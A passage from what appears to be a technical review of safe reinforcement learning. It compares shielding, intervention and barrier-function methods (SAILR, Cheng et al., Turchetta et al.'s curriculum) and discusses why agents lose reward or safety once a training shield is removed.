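A larger penalty lowers the limit on added risk. If the penalty is R instead of 1, the added risk is at most ε/R, and the loss of return is at most (R + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε. With R at 100, the same shortfall of 1 adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. The multiplier on P rises from 101 to 200, but this has no effect on the bound if the best safe policy never triggers an intervention.

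### When every action triggers an intervention

The guarantee fails if the agent can reach a state where every available action triggers an intervention. Suppose walking on the ledge earned 4 immediately and dash were the only action in B. In the modified process, an agent that walked and then proposed dash would get 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = 3.1, more than the 2 it would get for leaving. It would learn to walk, and without the backup policy it would dash every time. The trigger has to act earlier, at A, where the agent can still leave.

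Wagener and colleagues seem to have encountered this problem when they trained a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, to run forward quickly while keeping one part of its body within a height range. One version of SAILR used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. It had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe afterward. They think this was probably because the rule sometimes left the robot with no allowed action. Versions that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without the intervention mechanism.

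In a second task, a point robot earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay inside a smaller area. The backup policy braked. All three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training than three constrained methods, including CPO, and had higher return and better safety afterward. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than these methods, and its performance after training was comparable to CPO's. The experiments used ten random seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah. The experiments measured risk by distance from the unsafe region, which made the interventions more cautious than the basic theory requires.

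Neither task has a single distant reward, and SAILR may be less suitable for tasks that have one. On the ten-cell ledge, a preemptive shield always got a random agent to the end, given enough time. SAILR would also keep the agent from falling, but the modified episode would end at the first attempt to step off. A modified episode would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the reward, the same as without a shield. The policy would lose the exploration benefit, though the steps after an intervention could still help improve the risk estimate.

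### Absorbing the corrections into the policy

For a small task with a finite number of states, the designer can remove the shield by listing the action that the policy and the shield together execute in each state. On the ledge, the list would be "walk in A, careful in B", which the agent can follow without a shield.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is true of such a list if the shield's decision depends only on the listed state, but not of every optimal policy, because a policy that walks and proposes dash is also optimal behind a post-posed shield.

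A large task needs a neural network in place of the list, and the network can learn by imitating executed actions, as in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. If the shield replaces dash with careful in B, each override gives the network an example of choosing careful there. The network learns from this example whether or not the return was positive, unlike with a policy-gradient update that credits the executed action.

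But plain imitation copies whatever the shield does. If the shield replaces dash with crawl, the policy learns to crawl, which is worth only 1. This is a reason to give more weight to actions to which the critic assigns high values, as that method does. The policy also only approximates the shielded behavior, and its training data contains only states the agent reached with the shield on.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, have a network learn the corrections themselves. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter makes the smallest correction that ensures

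h(s′) ≥ (1 − β) h(s)

for a fixed β between 0 and 1. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and β is 0.1, a robot that is a meter away can't come closer than 90 centimeters in one step.

Each training round starts from the actions the previous controller executed:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the filter adds a correction.
2. After the round, a second network learns to predict the corrections made so far.
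3. In the next round, the controller adds the predicted correction to the policy's output before the filter checks the result.

In the steering example, suppose the policy proposes 0.9 and the filter subtracts 0.5 to reach the safe limit of 0.4. In the next round, the second network subtracts 0.5 in advance, so the agent explores around 0.4 instead of 0.9. Before, the filter would have turned nearly every proposal into 0.4, but now the agent can try 0.3 and find out whether it is better.

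Cheng and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright, using a model with a 40% error in both mass and length. The controllers kept the pendulum in the safe region throughout training. Early on, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of that region. In representative trials of the final controllers, the filter made no corrections.

In another experiment, the controllers drove the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep a minimum distance of 2 meters. The filtered controllers never violated this limit, while almost all trials with unfiltered versions had collisions, even late in training. With TRPO, the filtered controller also learned faster and earned more reward than the unfiltered one. With another algorithm, DDPG, the filtered controller stayed safe but never learned to drive well.

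An inactive filter is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the controller would be safe without it. The final controller still includes the filter along with the policy and the correction network, and Cheng and colleagues report no test without the filter. The safety guarantee comes from the filter alone. If the correction network subtracted 0.47 instead of 0.5 in the steering example, the command would be 0.43, just outside the safe range.

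The theory guarantees a limit on how much the return of the controller without its latest correction can fall from one round to the next. This guarantee requires the exact sum of past corrections, so it may not hold when a network replaces that sum.

CBF-RL teaches the policy through the reward, and its humanoid robot ran without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence*, by contrast, keeps the training filter on permanently.

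### A curriculum of interventions

A curriculum trains an agent in stages, usually from easier to harder. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) describe a teacher that rescues a student agent in different ways at different stages. They assume the rescues won't be available after training, since a motion-capture system that prevents collisions, for example, may exist only in the laboratory.

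Each type of intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student next. The student earns nothing for the step in which the teacher rescues it, and the expected number of rescues per episode must stay below a limit τ. The expected number of failures that still happen must stay below another limit, κ′. If the final policy may fail at most κ times per episode on average, the teacher chooses limits so that

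τ + κ′ ≤ κ

Any student that meets these limits will be safe enough without the teacher, because it can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or already failed to rescue it. With τ at 0.1 and κ′ at 0, the student fails in at most 10% of episodes without the teacher. Training is safe under a separate condition, that the student can't reach an unsafe state without first entering a trigger state.

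The type of rescue affects what the student learns. Suppose a student dashes half the time in B, and a soft reset puts it back in B to try again. If each rescue costs one step, the value v of B satisfies

v = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.9v

so v is about 2.73, compared with 3 for a student that is always careful. The soft reset makes dashing nearly harmless unless the limit on rescues is strict. A hard reset, which sends the student back to the start, resembles a real failure more closely, but a student on the ten-cell ledge would rarely reach the end.

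Turchetta and colleagues observed both problems in *Frozen Lake*, a grid world in which the agent slips sideways on 20% of its moves. With hard resets alone, the students didn't explore enough to reach the goal. With soft resets, they reached it, but their performance without the teacher stopped improving because they had learned to rely on those resets. The best curriculum started with soft resets and then switched to hard ones.

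The teacher found this curriculum by training 30 students in turn. It adjusted the order of interventions and the levels of return and constraint violation at which a student moved on. The students used PPO with a penalty that rose when they broke a limit.

In *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad without sensing its distance from the rough ground around it. Interventions stopped the craft when it approached the ground dangerously, using either a narrow or a wide safe corridor. The best curriculum began with the narrow one and then switched to the wide one. Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students in each condition and tested them without any interventions:

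| Training | Return | Successful landings | Failures in testing | Number of training failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor only | 183.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide corridor only | 210.6 | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Curriculum | 233.8 | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No interventions | 236.3 | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The curriculum nearly matched unprotected training while avoiding almost all of its failures. It also worked for students with noisy sensors or smaller networks, so a designer might be able to reuse it. But a spacecraft that fails in 10.5% of landings isn't safe. The theory guarantees safety only for students that meet both limits, and doesn't ensure that a particular student will meet them with limited training.

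Unlike gradual removal, the curriculum protects the student throughout training, because it makes rescues less forgiving instead of less frequent. However, it requires training a series of students first. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) avoids this by adjusting a safety budget while a single agent trains, using rules of thumb instead of a trained teacher.

### Why the *Snake* agents lost more than Carr's agents

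Carr and colleagues' agents kept much of their reward after losing the shield, while the *Snake* agents lost many more games than agents trained without a shield. The results conflict less on safety than on reward. Even after further training, Carr and colleagues' agents that lost the shield suddenly broke the rule 502 times. The reward curves don't show these violations directly, because they average six tasks on a scale of 0 to 1. In Avoid, an agent that hides in its corner scores 0.45 without approaching the goal.

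There is still a real disagreement about whether earlier shielding helps an agent that will later act alone. In *Snake*, agents that had trained without a shield did best without one. In Carr's tasks, agents that had never had a shield broke the rule about twice as often after training as those that lost it suddenly. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Carr's tasks | *Snake* |
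|---|---|---|
| After removal | Up to 4,000 more training episodes | Tests with no further learning |
| Main rewards | Mostly for completing the task | For apples collected along the way |
| Cost of failure | −1,000 in Avoid and Obstacle, only the lost reward in Refuel and Evade | A negative reward and a lost game |

The explanation with the most direct support is how the shield is removed. Carr compared sudden and gradual removal on the same tasks with the same algorithm, and counted 502 violations after training with sudden removal and 5 with gradual removal. But all of these agents could learn from their mistakes after the shield was removed, while the *Snake* agents couldn't. No experiment has isolated the effect of that difference or tested gradual removal in *Snake*.

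Sparse rewards could matter because an agent that rarely finds the goal on its own has a lot to gain from training with a shield, even if it loses some of that gain when the shield is removed. The μRTS results fit this explanation. Agents that lost their mask after training did better than agents trained without one only on the larger maps, where unmasked agents rarely found a reward. The evidence is indirect, because larger maps also have more invalid actions.

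Limited observation could have a similar effect. When Carr and colleagues let agents see the full state, the agents learned well even without a shield. They also tried more frequent rewards, which sped up early learning but sometimes reduced final performance and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. In both experiments, however, the shield was either on or off for the whole run, so the results don't show what happens when the shield is removed.

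The size of the failure penalty is also untested as an explanation. The *Snake* and drone experiments varied penalties for overrides, which the agent receives while the shield is still on. A large failure penalty might help an agent that keeps learning after the shield is removed, but it can't change a policy that has stopped learning. A penalty also doesn't always prevent failures during training. Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agent kept falling into lava despite losing a point each time.

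The two studies also used different algorithms for their main results, REINFORCE and deep Q-learning. A cleaner comparison would test Carr's agents right after the switch, before they learn anything more, and let the *Snake* agents keep training without their shield.
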